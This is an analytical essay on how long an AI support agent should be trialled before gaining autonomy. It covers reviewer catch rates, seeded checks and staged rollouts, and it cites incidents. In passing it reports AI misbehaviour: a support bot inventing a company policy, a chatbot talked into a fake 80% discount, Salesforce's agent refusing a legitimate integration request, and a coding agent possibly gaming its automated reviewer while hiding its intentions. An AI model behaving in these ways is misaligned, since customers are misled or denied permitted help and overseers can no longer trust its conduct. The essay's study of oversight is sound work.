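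A large fleet can reach the required mileage quickly. SFCTA calculates in *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), its response to the draft rules, that 100 cars each driving 25 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days and could complete both stages in less than two months. It also notes that Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in the city, had tested for millions of miles before one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. SFCTA asked for at least a million miles per stage, but the final rules kept the minimum at 50,000.

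A higher mileage requirement would have slowed down small fleets more than large ones. The 100 cars would need 400 days to drive a million miles, but 2,000 cars driving the same daily distance would again need only 20. Twenty days of summer driving would not include winter roads for either fleet. To guarantee driving on winter roads, the rule would need a minimum time or a requirement about driving conditions.

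California has a requirement of the second kind. The miles must come from throughout the vehicle's "operational design domain", meaning the roads and conditions for which the maker designed it. SFCTA considers this too loose, because a company could name the whole state as its domain and drive the length of the state and back 30 times. A shop could set a stricter rule by requiring at least 40 of its 300 conversations from each weekday and 20 from the first two days of a month. The agent couldn't meet those conditions in a day and a half, so a well-designed count can achieve much of what a minimum time does. The shop would still need to wait for late complaints, since even the last conversation may lead to one.

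A minimum number of cases can also be met with old data, as California's rules for heavy trucks show. Manufacturers may count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward the 500,000 required at each stage, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that there is no limit on how long ago the trucks drove them. The department considers the quality and relevance of the data. If the driving software has changed a great deal since then, the old miles are weaker evidence of how the truck will drive now. Similarly, if a shop has replaced its agent's model, conversations from before the change are weaker evidence of how the agent will behave.

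### Quiet weeks and hasty promotions

A minimum time alone tests almost nothing if an agent handles few conversations, because the time passes whether or not customers use the agent. An agent with one conversation a day has only 14 after two weeks, and even Salesforce's first release led to fewer than 150. An agent that handled no conversations could get through eight weeks without a critical incident.

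Defenders of a minimum time can reply that it also stops managers from promoting an agent hastily. Suppose a manager wants the busy shop's agent to answer customers before Christmas. She checks its acceptance rate to date every evening and will promote it the first time the rate is above 95%. If 6% of the agent's drafts need correction, its true acceptance rate is 94% and it should fail. Yet it has a 23% chance of being above 95% after the first day's 200 drafts, and about a 36% chance of being above it on at least one evening in four weeks. If she checked only once, after the full four weeks, the agent would almost certainly fail. With a four-week minimum, her daily checks do no harm because she can't act on a good early result.

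Fixing the number of drafts in advance would also protect the shop from this. But a manager in a hurry can reach 300 drafts sooner by giving the agent more customers or sending it the easy requests, while she can't shorten a four-week minimum. She can, however, wait out the four weeks with an agent that does almost nothing. Requiring both the time and the number of drafts prevents both shortcuts, provided that someone other than this manager decides on exceptions.

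The risk that a manager will rush is a reason to set a fixed date, but not to choose any particular one. Three weeks would restrain the manager in the same way as four, so the length still has to be based on the shop's cases, its business cycle and how long its errors take to surface.

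## Why a record built under review can mislead

Suppose the busy shop's agent gets 8% of its drafts wrong, and the staff who approve them notice 60% of the errors. Staff then correct 4.8% of the drafts and accept 95.2%, so the agent passes the Agentic Trust Framework's 95% requirement. On an average day, 16 of its 200 drafts are wrong. Staff catch nine or ten, and customers receive the other six or seven. After the promotion, nobody checks the replies before they go out, so customers receive all 16.

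### Two quantities in one percentage

The acceptance rate depends on how often the agent is wrong and on how often the reviewer notices. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate and $d$ the catch rate, meaning the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. If reviewers leave correct drafts alone, the acceptance rate is

$$A=1-e\,d$$

An agent passes a 95% requirement whenever $e$ is below $0.05/d$, so the requirement becomes more lenient as reviewers become less attentive.

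| Catch rate | Highest error rate that can still pass | Wrong replies a day at that rate, without review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10 |
| 80% | 6.3% | 12 or 13 |
| 60% | 8.3% | 17 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 25 |
| 20% | 25% | 50 |

With a catch rate just under 5%, an agent that was wrong every time would pass.

Streaks of clean drafts have the same weakness. If an agent makes errors in 10% of its drafts, the chance that reviewers find no errors in ten drafts in a row is 35% when they notice every error, but 54% when they notice only 60% of them.

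The Digital Apprentice's requirement that the correction rate fall can reward inattention. Suppose each window of 50 drafts contains four errors. Reviewers catch three of them in the first window but, now tired, only two in the fourth. The correction rate drops from 6% to 4%, which satisfies both of the rule's numerical conditions if the limit is 5%, although the agent hasn't improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They say a company should monitor how engaged its reviewers are, but their promotion formula doesn't include engagement.

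### How closely people read what they approve

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed empirical studies of people working with automated systems. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't cure it. The paper also describes automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or overlook something because the aid didn't flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it occurred in teams too. A shop whose staff approve drafts between phone calls therefore has the conditions for complacency, and can't rely on reminders to be careful or on a second approver.

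Most of the recent figures come from coding agents, which traditionally ask a programmer for permission before running a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands, or they may just prefer a different plan.

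Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of attention. A research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If errors were counted by reviewers' rejections, a drop from 17% to 5% would make an agent with a constant error rate appear to have cut its errors by about 70%.

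The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A shop's staff, who have to deal with the customer afterwards, may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that replaces most of these requests, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a shop, but the decline within a session is a good reason to measure attention at both the start and the end of a shift.

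Supervision also changes over months. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A shop's staff can't easily replace approval with interruption, because a reply has already reached the customer by the time anyone objects to it.

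Some reviewers miss errors because the approval request leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to their files. In the shop, a reviewer who sees only a friendly message and "$40 refund" can't judge whether the refund is allowed. The screen should also show the delivery date, the return limit and the original means of payment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that such previews make reviewers more careful.

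Doctors who review AI-written replies to patients do nearly the same job as the shop's staff in approval mode. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't adequately fix the errors. If that range is the number of doctors who missed the error in each draft, 25% to 35% of them caught each one, and some must have edited a faulty draft but left the error in. The study is small, but 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe, so asking reviewers whether they trust the agent is no substitute for testing whether they catch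 its errors.

### Seeded checks on reviewers

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate approval and detection rates for the automated reviewer of OpenAI's own coding agent. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests it received and rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. The team used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests to measure detection.

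A shop can do the same with its human reviewers by means of seeded checks, which are cases with a known right answer slipped into the normal work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output because a missed one is direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has slipped. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. Someone who doesn't review drafts collects mistakes the agent made during the read-only period. They plant similar ones in correct drafts, for example by changing a 30-day return limit to 60 or sending a refund to the wrong card.
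2. The software puts these drafts into the normal queue at random times, including the end of a shift. Staff know that checks take place but not which drafts are involved.
3. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software holds the reply back and returns the original draft for an ordinary review. Anthropic's experiment had a similar safeguard, since the vendor changed only the text on the tester's screen and never the command behind it.
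4. The shop counts a catch only if the reviewer removed the planted error. Rewriting the greeting doesn't count.
5. The reviewer learns the result soon afterwards, and the shop leaves the planted drafts out of the agent's acceptance rate.

Suppose the shop plants 40 errors over four weeks, fewer than two a day, and reviewers catch 24. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{40}}\approx 0.15$$

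The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If staff corrected 4.8% of the agent's real drafts, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e=\frac{1-A}{\hat d}=\frac{0.048}{0.60}=8\%$$

The corrected acceptance rate is therefore 92% instead of 95.2%. The agent's error rate would be 6.4% with a catch rate of 75%, and 10.7% with a catch rate of 45%. The error rate exceeds a 5% limit across this whole range, so 40 checks are enough for this decision even though the catch rate is imprecise. An agent closer to the limit would need more checks, and narrowing the catch rate's margin of error to five points takes about 370 planted errors.

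The shop could instead require a higher acceptance rate. With a catch rate of 60%, an agent needs an acceptance rate above 97% to show an error rate below 5%. To allow for a catch rate as low as 45%, the shop should require almost 98%.

This correction assumes that planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. An experienced colleague may spot "60 days" immediately but miss a plausible sentence about a voucher that the shop no longer accepts. Catch rates probably also differ between kinds of error, but dividing the 40 checks among four kinds leaves only ten for each, which gives each rate a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Planting far more errors would narrow that margin, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to read more closely than usual.

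The shop can check the result by having someone carefully reread a random sample of accepted drafts. If the error rate is 8% and the catch rate 60%, about 3.4% of accepted drafts are wrong, so a sample of 300 should include about ten wrong ones. This takes more staff time than seeding, but it uses the agent's own mistakes.

If the catch rate turns out to be low, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the output. Paying staff by the number of tickets they close gives them a reason to approve quickly.

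### Seeded checks on the agent

A company can also give the agent itself cases with known answers. AWS injects synthetic cases into a small share of live traffic and compares the agent's tool calls with a list of which tools it should use, in what order, and which it must not use. AWS checks the calls instead of the wording because a language model can phrase the same correct reply in many ways. It keeps the results out of its production metrics so that the synthetic cases don't distort figures about real customers.

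For the shop, the invented customer might ask to return a lamp delivered 45 days ago. The agent should identify her and read the order but must not call the refund tool. The shop needs a test account and a test order so that a wrong refund doesn't move real money.

Because the shop knows the right answer in advance, the result doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer. But an agent could make the right calls in this case and still write that the customer has 60 days, so the shop also has to check the reply, at least for a few facts such as the return limit. The shop learns only about the cases somebody thought to write, so these checks supplement the live record but can't replace it.

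### Edits that don't fix an error

Reviewers can also make an agent look worse than it is. If they reword one in ten correct drafts because they prefer a warmer greeting, an agent that makes no mistakes will need, on average, as many drafts to complete a streak as an agent that gets 10% of its drafts wrong.

Such edits are common where staff write to people they know. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly every AI draft before sending it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a Dutch-speaking setting, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the AI's draft. They used more than a tenth of the draft's text in less than half of those messages.

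In one example from that study, a clinician changed both the style and the substance of a draft in the same edit. The draft told a patient who had had norovirus to send in a stool sample after three weeks. The clinician added some sympathy and also changed the wait to four weeks. Researchers often use edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, but it doesn't distinguish changes in style from changes in substance. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" alters one character, while a sentence of sympathy adds dozens.

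If the shop counts every edit as a correction, it also needs to know $f$, the share of correct drafts that reviewers change. It can estimate this by seeding drafts that it knows to be right. The share of all drafts that reviewers change is then $r=e\,d+(1-e)f$, which gives

$$e=\frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

If reviewers change 14% of all drafts and 10% of correct ones, and catch 60% of faulty ones, the agent's error rate is again 8%, although its raw acceptance rate is only 86%. The formula becomes unreliable when $d$ and $f$ are close, because reviewers then change correct and faulty drafts almost equally often.

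Counting only material corrections is simpler. Newlin's rule already ignores formatting. The shop could define a correction as material if the original draft would have misinformed the customer about something she might act on, moved money wrongly, broken a policy or disclosed someone else's data. The person editing a draft would choose a reason from a short list, such as a wrong amount, a wrong recipient, missing information or style. Weber and Taneja's quality rubric similarly gives voice and style one score and scores safety and the use of approved sources separately. Tone can occasionally be material too, since a cheerful reply to someone closing a dead relative's account does harm even if every fact in it is right.

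The shop should test its definition of a correction before it starts counting. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding software company Cursor ran the same case through its automated reviewer repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the usual cause was an unclear rule. A shop could give the same 30 edited drafts to three colleagues and clarify the definition wherever they disagree. Someone other than the manager who wants the promotion should settle disputed cases, because relabelling a correction as a style edit raises the acceptance rate.

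### Employees on probation

Woodruff and Newlin both compare agents with employees who have yet to prove themselves. *Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) provides good evidence on how real employees behave when probation ends. It follows 858 people hired by a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for roughly their first 12 weeks, after which Italian law strongly protected them against dismissal.

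Ichino and Riphahn recorded sick days for each person's first 52 weeks, covering 44,616 weeks of work. Absence rose from 0.68% of working time during probation (just under two days a year) to 1.50% afterwards (almost four days). The difference hardly changed when they accounted for the season, the employees' characteristics, the branch and a gradual trend over time.

Their journal article, *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (2005), reports that the increase in absence was clearest among men. It argues that absence would have risen smoothly, instead of jumping when protection began, if people had gradually learned the bank's customs or become less worried about their careers. Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, found similar jumps among white-collar and public-sector workers.

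Sick days are an imperfect measure of effort. Ichino and Riphahn point out that staff on probation may have come to work ill, possibly infecting colleagues. Absence stayed low after probation, so most of the good behaviour evidently continued.

The explanation for the jump doesn't apply to an ordinary software agent. The bank's employees knew when their probation ended and risked losing their jobs before then. A shop's agent has no wage or contract, and if it receives the same instructions and messages, it will make errors at about the same rate whether or not an employee reads its drafts. The shop can help keep conditions the same by not mentioning human review in the agent's instructions. Some caution is still warranted, because Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts by OpenAI's coding agent to game its automated reviewer, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could submit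 requests that look harmless.

The people around the agent respond to incentives. A vendor may assign its best engineers to a customer until the agent is promoted and then move them elsewhere, and the shop's project team may fix faults faster while management is watching. A good trial record is then partly due to their work, and the shop can expect the same results after promotion only if that support continues.

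## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of incidents

While the shop's agent waits for a promotion, staff keep doing work that it could do. The shop can compare that cost with the loss a wait might prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has a serious fault nobody has found, $q$ the chance that the wait reveals it, $L$ the loss it would otherwise cause, $s$ the daily saving from the promotion and $T$ the number of days. Waiting pays when

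$$p\,q\,L>s\,T$$

Suppose the shop estimates a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would cost $300,000, and an 80% chance that waiting four weeks would reveal it. Promoting the agent would save $4 on each of its 200 daily conversations, or $800 a day. Waiting 28 days then avoids an expected loss of $24,000 and costs $22,400 in lost savings, so it is barely worthwhile. These figures are invented, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

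| Change to the example | Expected loss avoided | Cost of 28 days | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $22,400 | Just |
| 5% chance of a fault | $12,000 | $22,400 | No |
| The wait reveals 50% of faults | $15,000 | $22,400 | No |
| The fault costs $1 million | $80,000 | $22,400 | Yes |
| Promotion saves $1,600 a day | $24,000 | $44,800 | No |
| Promotion saves $200 a day | $24,000 | $5,600 | Yes |

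The shop can use its payroll to estimate the daily saving, but it has to guess the other inputs. A manager who wants a particular answer can usually get it by adjusting the estimated chance of a fault.

### Where a four-week wait stops paying

The formula compares 28 days with no wait at all, although the first week usually reveals more than the fourth. Suppose that a fault which is still hidden has the same chance of coming to light every day. If the shop finds 80% of faults in 28 days, the share it finds in $T$ days is

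$$q(T)=1-0.2^{\,T/28}$$

| Days waited | Share of faults found | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33% | $9,900 | $5,600 | $4,300 |
| 14 | 55% | $16,600 | $11,200 | $5,400 |
| 21 | 70% | $21,000 | $16,800 | $4,200 |
| 28 | 80% | $24,000 | $22,400 | $1,600 |
| 56 | 96% | $28,800 | $44,800 | −$16,000 |

The best wait is about 13 days. The last two of the four weeks cost $11,200 and avoid only $7,400 in expected losses, so the shop should not wait for them, even though the whole period passes the original test. The best wait rises to 34 days if the fault would cost $1 million. If it would cost $100,000, even the first day of waiting costs more than the roughly $560 in expected losses it avoids.

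In practice, faults don't show up this evenly. If the shop charges for subscriptions on the 1st, it shouldn't end the wait on the 31st. The cost of waiting also depends on the level. If approving a draft takes half as much work as writing a reply, an agent in approval mode already provides half the saving. Each further day then costs $400, and the best wait lengthens to about 25 days.

### Salesforce's planned four weeks

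Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company put its agent, Agentforce, on its own help site. Salesforce sells Agentforce, so the account is also marketing. The team began planning in mid-2024 and designed a four-week rollout with limited exposure and close monitoring. The agent went live that October for about 10% of signed-in users, in English only. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told the technology news site VentureBeat that he recalled 126 conversations in the first week, few enough for his team to read them all.

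Several faults appeared in the early weeks. When customers mentioned the products "live chat" or "Digital Engagement", the agent treated this as a request to speak to a human. It recommended a competitor's product to one customer. The team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help someone connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce's software. (In VentureBeat's version, the team had banned competitors' names from the start as a precaution.) The team replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. Another customer asked about a recent update and got an answer from 2018 release notes. The team then cleaned up its help articles and deleted those that nobody had used for a year.

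A read-only period could have exposed most of these faults, since a colleague can see from a draft that the release notes are seven years old. It would probably have missed the problem with hand-offs, which appears only when customers can object to the agent's replies. At first the agent passed only 1% of conversations to staff, and the Salesforce team celebrated. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a human while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made hand-offs easier, and the rate rose to about 5%. A promotion rule that rewarded a low hand-off rate would have favoured the earlier, worse version.

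A few weeks after the launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team they were being too conservative. Mistakes had become rare by then, according to Salesforce, and the team dropped its gradual schedule. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* reports that the agent had handled 500,000 conversations after six months. By early July 2025 it had handled a million and was handling 45,000 a week. Fisher (2026), in *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*, reports a total of 4 million by May 2026, twice as many as staff handled.

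There is a good statistical argument for Benioff's push. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 72% chance of turning up in 126 conversations, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only a 12% chance. At 45,000 conversations a week, the rarer fault would occur about 45 times a week. However, a small team can't read that many conversations, so the company would need another way to notice the fault.

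Salesforce claims annualised savings of over $100 million on its help site, or about $274,000 a day. At that rate, a 28-day wait costs $7.7 million. Using the shop's 10% and 80%, the wait would be worthwhile only if the fault cost more than $96 million. But the company was saving far less when the agent had 126 conversations a week.

The savings are also hard to check. In mid-2025 the agent resolved 84% of queries by the company's count, but the number of support cases fell by only 5%. Many of the resolved queries would presumably never have become support cases. According to HR Dive, Benioff later said that the support workforce had shrunk from about 9,000 to about 5,000 people and that customer satisfaction had held steady.

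Salesforce doesn't report how often the agent made mistakes before and after the push, so the push's success doesn't show that four weeks would have been too long. The company also moved faster in giving customers access to the agent than in giving the agent authority to act. In summer 2025 the agent mainly explained to customers how to fix a problem, and Salesforce was still planning to let it make the fix itself.

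### Errors that reached customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

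Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. A reviewer who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have caught the error, either in approval mode or in a read-only period that included a bereavement question. Limiting the chatbot to fewer customers would have reduced the number of people it misinformed, but wouldn't have corrected the error.

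Moffatt applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat, but an Air Canada representative did not admit until day 89 that the chatbot's words were misleading. An eight-week trial that began on the day of the chat would have ended before the admission. A company that counts only confirmed errors can therefore finish a trial with none on record by handling complaints slowly.

The award also shows that little of the harm may appear in a company's accounts. Moffatt had to pursue the airline for over a year to recover about C$650 in fares. If the shop includes only its own losses in $L$, it will wait less time than would be best for its customers.

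The shop could ask an insurer for a quote to help estimate its own losses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London launched cover in May 2025 for court claims arising from AI errors, sold through a startup called Armilla. The quote would reflect the insurer's estimate of expected losses from claims, plus its costs and profit, but it wouldn't include losses from customers who leave without suing.

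Cursor's main worry was losing customers. In April 2025, its coding software began logging people out when they switched devices. Customers who asked why received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot. According to eWeek, the email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes reports of cancelled subscriptions but doesn't give a number. The article also describes an apology from a co-founder, who said the company was looking into a bug.

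A read-only period that ended before the bug appeared would have contained no questions about it. The shop could instead test for the underlying weakness by asking the agent about invented problems that none of its articles cover and checking whether it makes up an answer. Approval mode would probably have worked, because a colleague is likely to notice a company policy they have never heard of. Letting the agent answer fewer customers would have helped little. If 20 customers ask about a bug and the agent answers 10% of them at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets the false answer, and one angry post can be enough to cause an incident.

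A case from February 2026 is less certain, because the reports rely on an anonymous Reddit post by someone who said they owned a small British business. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports that a customer talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, placed an order for over £8,000 and threatened to sue when the owner tried to cancel. Sing Tao Headline (2026), a Hong Kong news outlet, adds that the conversation lasted an hour, that the chatbot made up a discount code, and that it had worked well for over six months.

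If the story is true, the chatbot had a clean record for almost twice as long as the Agentic Trust Framework's 14 weeks. Ordinary customers don't spend an hour bargaining with a chatbot, so a longer wait was unlikely to reveal the fault. A tester playing a manipulative customer might have found it in an afternoon. The shop's rules already required human approval for discounts, but evidently nothing stopped the chatbot from offering one. Having a person approve every reply would have prevented this, but it would also have defeated the chatbot's main purpose, which was to answer customers between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when nobody was at work.

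### Companies that cut staff too soon

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI handled two-thirds of customer service chats within a month of launch and did the work of 700 agents. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", as Gizmodo and Fortune (2025) report. Klarna began hiring people again, but March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that it also kept its AI.

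Siemiatkowski described a general decline in quality rather than one serious error. An agent can pass every check on individual drafts and still leave customers less satisfied than staff would. An A/B test lasting a few months could have detected this, but moving two-thirds of all chats to the agent within a month left little time for one.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because its new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union, which took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, disputes this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, writing that calls were rising and that managers offered overtime and had team leaders answer phones. The union also writes that the bank admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last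 for months. The bank told Information Age that its initial assessment had been an error, apologised and let the 45 people stay.

No read-only period or approval mode would have caught this, because the published accounts don't involve wrong answers by the bot. The bank needed a waiting period before the job cuts. The shop saves the $800 a day only once it spends less on staff or gives them other useful work. If it keeps its staff for two months after promoting the agent in case calls rise, the agent saves little during that time, so waiting somewhat longer to promote it costs little too.

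From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that has to keep staff available for these calls saves less by promoting its agent, so it loses less by delaying the promotion.

### Refund caps and small exposure

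The shop can also reduce the possible loss instead of waiting to find the fault. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay six improper refunds a day, averaging $1,000 each, and nobody notices for 50 days. The loss is $300,000. If the shop caps the agent's refunds at $100 and sends larger ones to staff, the same fault can cost at most $30,000. The expected loss that a 28-day wait avoids falls from $24,000 to $2,400, which equals only three days of the saving.

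The $100 cap costs the shop little. If half of its 20 daily refunds are above $100, staff handle ten more conversations a day at $4 each, or about $40. The shop also needs a limit on total refunds per day, since someone who discovers the cap can ask for many refunds of $99.

Cutting exposure to 10% also reduces the wrong refunds from $6,000 a day to $600, but it gives up $720 of the $800 daily saving. Whether it reduces the total loss depends on how the shop finds the fault. If customers spot it in their monthly statements, the shop still finds it after 50 days and loses $30,000 instead of $300,000. But if somebody notices only after 300 wrong refunds, that takes 500 days at 10% exposure instead of 50, and the shop still loses $300,000.

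Limiting an agent's exposure works best when staff use the low volume to read a much larger share of the conversations, as Salesforce's team did with its first 126. It also helps with faults that a cap doesn't cover, such as false promises, unless a single case could cause most of the damage.

### How LinkedIn speeds up its releases

LinkedIn has studied how fast to increase the exposure of new website features. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. A typical one went through four increases in exposure, which the paper calls ramps, of about six days each. Teams chose their own steps and used over 300 different sequences in 2015. They spent almost as long at 5% exposure (6 days) as at 50% (6.5 days), although a 50% test measures the effect of a feature much more precisely. If a share $x$ of users gets the new version, the variance of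 the measured difference is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x(1-x)}$$

For a fixed number of users, the variance of a measured effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users exposed. This factor is about 21 at 5% exposure and 4 at 50%, so Xu and colleagues use the small early steps only to check for danger and measure the effect at 50%. Staying at a small step can also lose more money. If a feature lowers revenue by 1%, two weeks at 10% exposure lose 40% more revenue than two days at 50%, but only the two days at 50% are enough to detect the drop.

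Their algorithm calculates a risk for each possible exposure:

$$R(x)=|\delta|\times g(r)\times h(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the relative change in a metric among the users the feature affects, and $r$ is the share of traffic it affects. The functions $g$ and $h$ raise very small values of $r$ and $x$ to a minimum and leave other values unchanged, so that a terrible feature counts as risky even if few people see it. The formula also treats improvements as risks, because LinkedIn had seen apparent gains that turned out to be bad, much like Salesforce's 1% hand-off rate.

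Suppose customers who ask for refunds make up 10% of conversations, and the shop's agent raises repeat contacts among them by 20%. At 25% exposure, the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.5%. If the shop tolerates at most 0.5%, it can raise exposure to 25% but not to 50%.

The true change is unknown, so each day the algorithm runs a sequential test, related to Wald's, on exposures of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. It moves to the largest exposure that the evidence supports as tolerable. If the evidence shows every exposure is too risky, it stops the release, and if the evidence is unclear, it waits another day. After seven unclear days, it recommends an increase anyway. The feature stays at 50% for at least a week, to cover every day of the week, before it can go to everyone.

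Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments with these rules. The algorithm took 71% of them to 50% exposure and flagged the other 29% as too risky. The experiments that reached 50% did so in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. In a separate check at 5% exposure, the algorithm recommended an increase after one day in 58% of experiments, and a full week of data confirmed every recommendation.

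The replay used only experiments that had spent at least a week at 50%, so it left out features that teams had withdrawn earlier, probably including the worst ones. It measured the time saved but not the harm to users.

The settings also suit LinkedIn better than a shop. The algorithm allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of rejecting a safe one. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn can spot bad experiments quickly, but a shop may not learn for weeks that its agent made a false promise. The rule about seven days of unclear results is dangerous for a small shop. At ten conversations a day and 10% exposure, it would expand the agent's audience after only seven conversations.

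### Setting a budget for losses

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, observe that many firms' guidelines for phased releases are ad hoc and qualitative. Their own method starts from the largest total loss a company will accept, $B$, and the chance $\alpha$ it will take of exceeding it. The company spreads this chance over the stages of the release, giving each stage $t$ a share $\Delta_t$ such that

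$$1-\prod_{t}(1-\Delta_t)\le\alpha$$

If the total allowed risk of exceeding the loss budget is 5% and there are ten stages, each stage is allowed about 0.5%. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to predict the loss for every possible group size. It then picks the largest group, up to half of the customers, for which the chance of exceeding the remaining budget is within that stage's allowance.

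In a simplified version, let $\mu$ be the expected extra cost per customer compared with staff, $\tau$ the uncertainty about that average, and $\sigma$ the variation between individual customers. The shop looks for the largest group size $m$ that satisfies

$$m\mu+2.58\sqrt{m^2\tau^2+m\sigma^2}\le B_{\text{left}}$$

where 2.58 is the value of the normal distribution that corresponds to a 0.5% risk.

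Suppose the shop has a budget of $2,000 for extra costs and expects the agent to cost the same as staff on average, with an uncertainty of $10. Individual cases vary by $50. The shop can start with 66 customers. If they cost no more than usual, the uncertainty shrinks and the next two groups can have 109 and then 141 customers. If the first 66 cost $10 more each, the shop has spent $660 of its budget and expects further losses, so the next group can have only 43. The full algorithm is more cautious because it allows for the fact that the shop can't observe what the same customers would have cost with staff.

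Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of data, with ten stages per release and a permitted risk of 5%. For most kinds of data, about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget, so the method was more cautious than necessary. It failed to control the risk when the new version got worse at every stage, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones.

They also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data that matched the real group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it held back part of the budget for later. The shop could use its past releases to work out how much loss it has implicitly been willing to risk.

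The method works well for deciding how many customers an agent should serve at a fixed level of authority, but poorly for promotions, because an agent that has just received the refund tool can cause losses that were not possible at any earlier stage. It can also underestimate the risk of a very rare disaster, since 66 ordinary conversations provide almost no evidence about the chance of a $300,000 loss.

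### Comparing one schedule with another

LinkedIn's replay compares schedules, but only for software features. There is much less published experience with agents. The healthcare team that followed the Framework tried only the times it recommended, and Salesforce did not keep a second group of customers on the original four-week plan.

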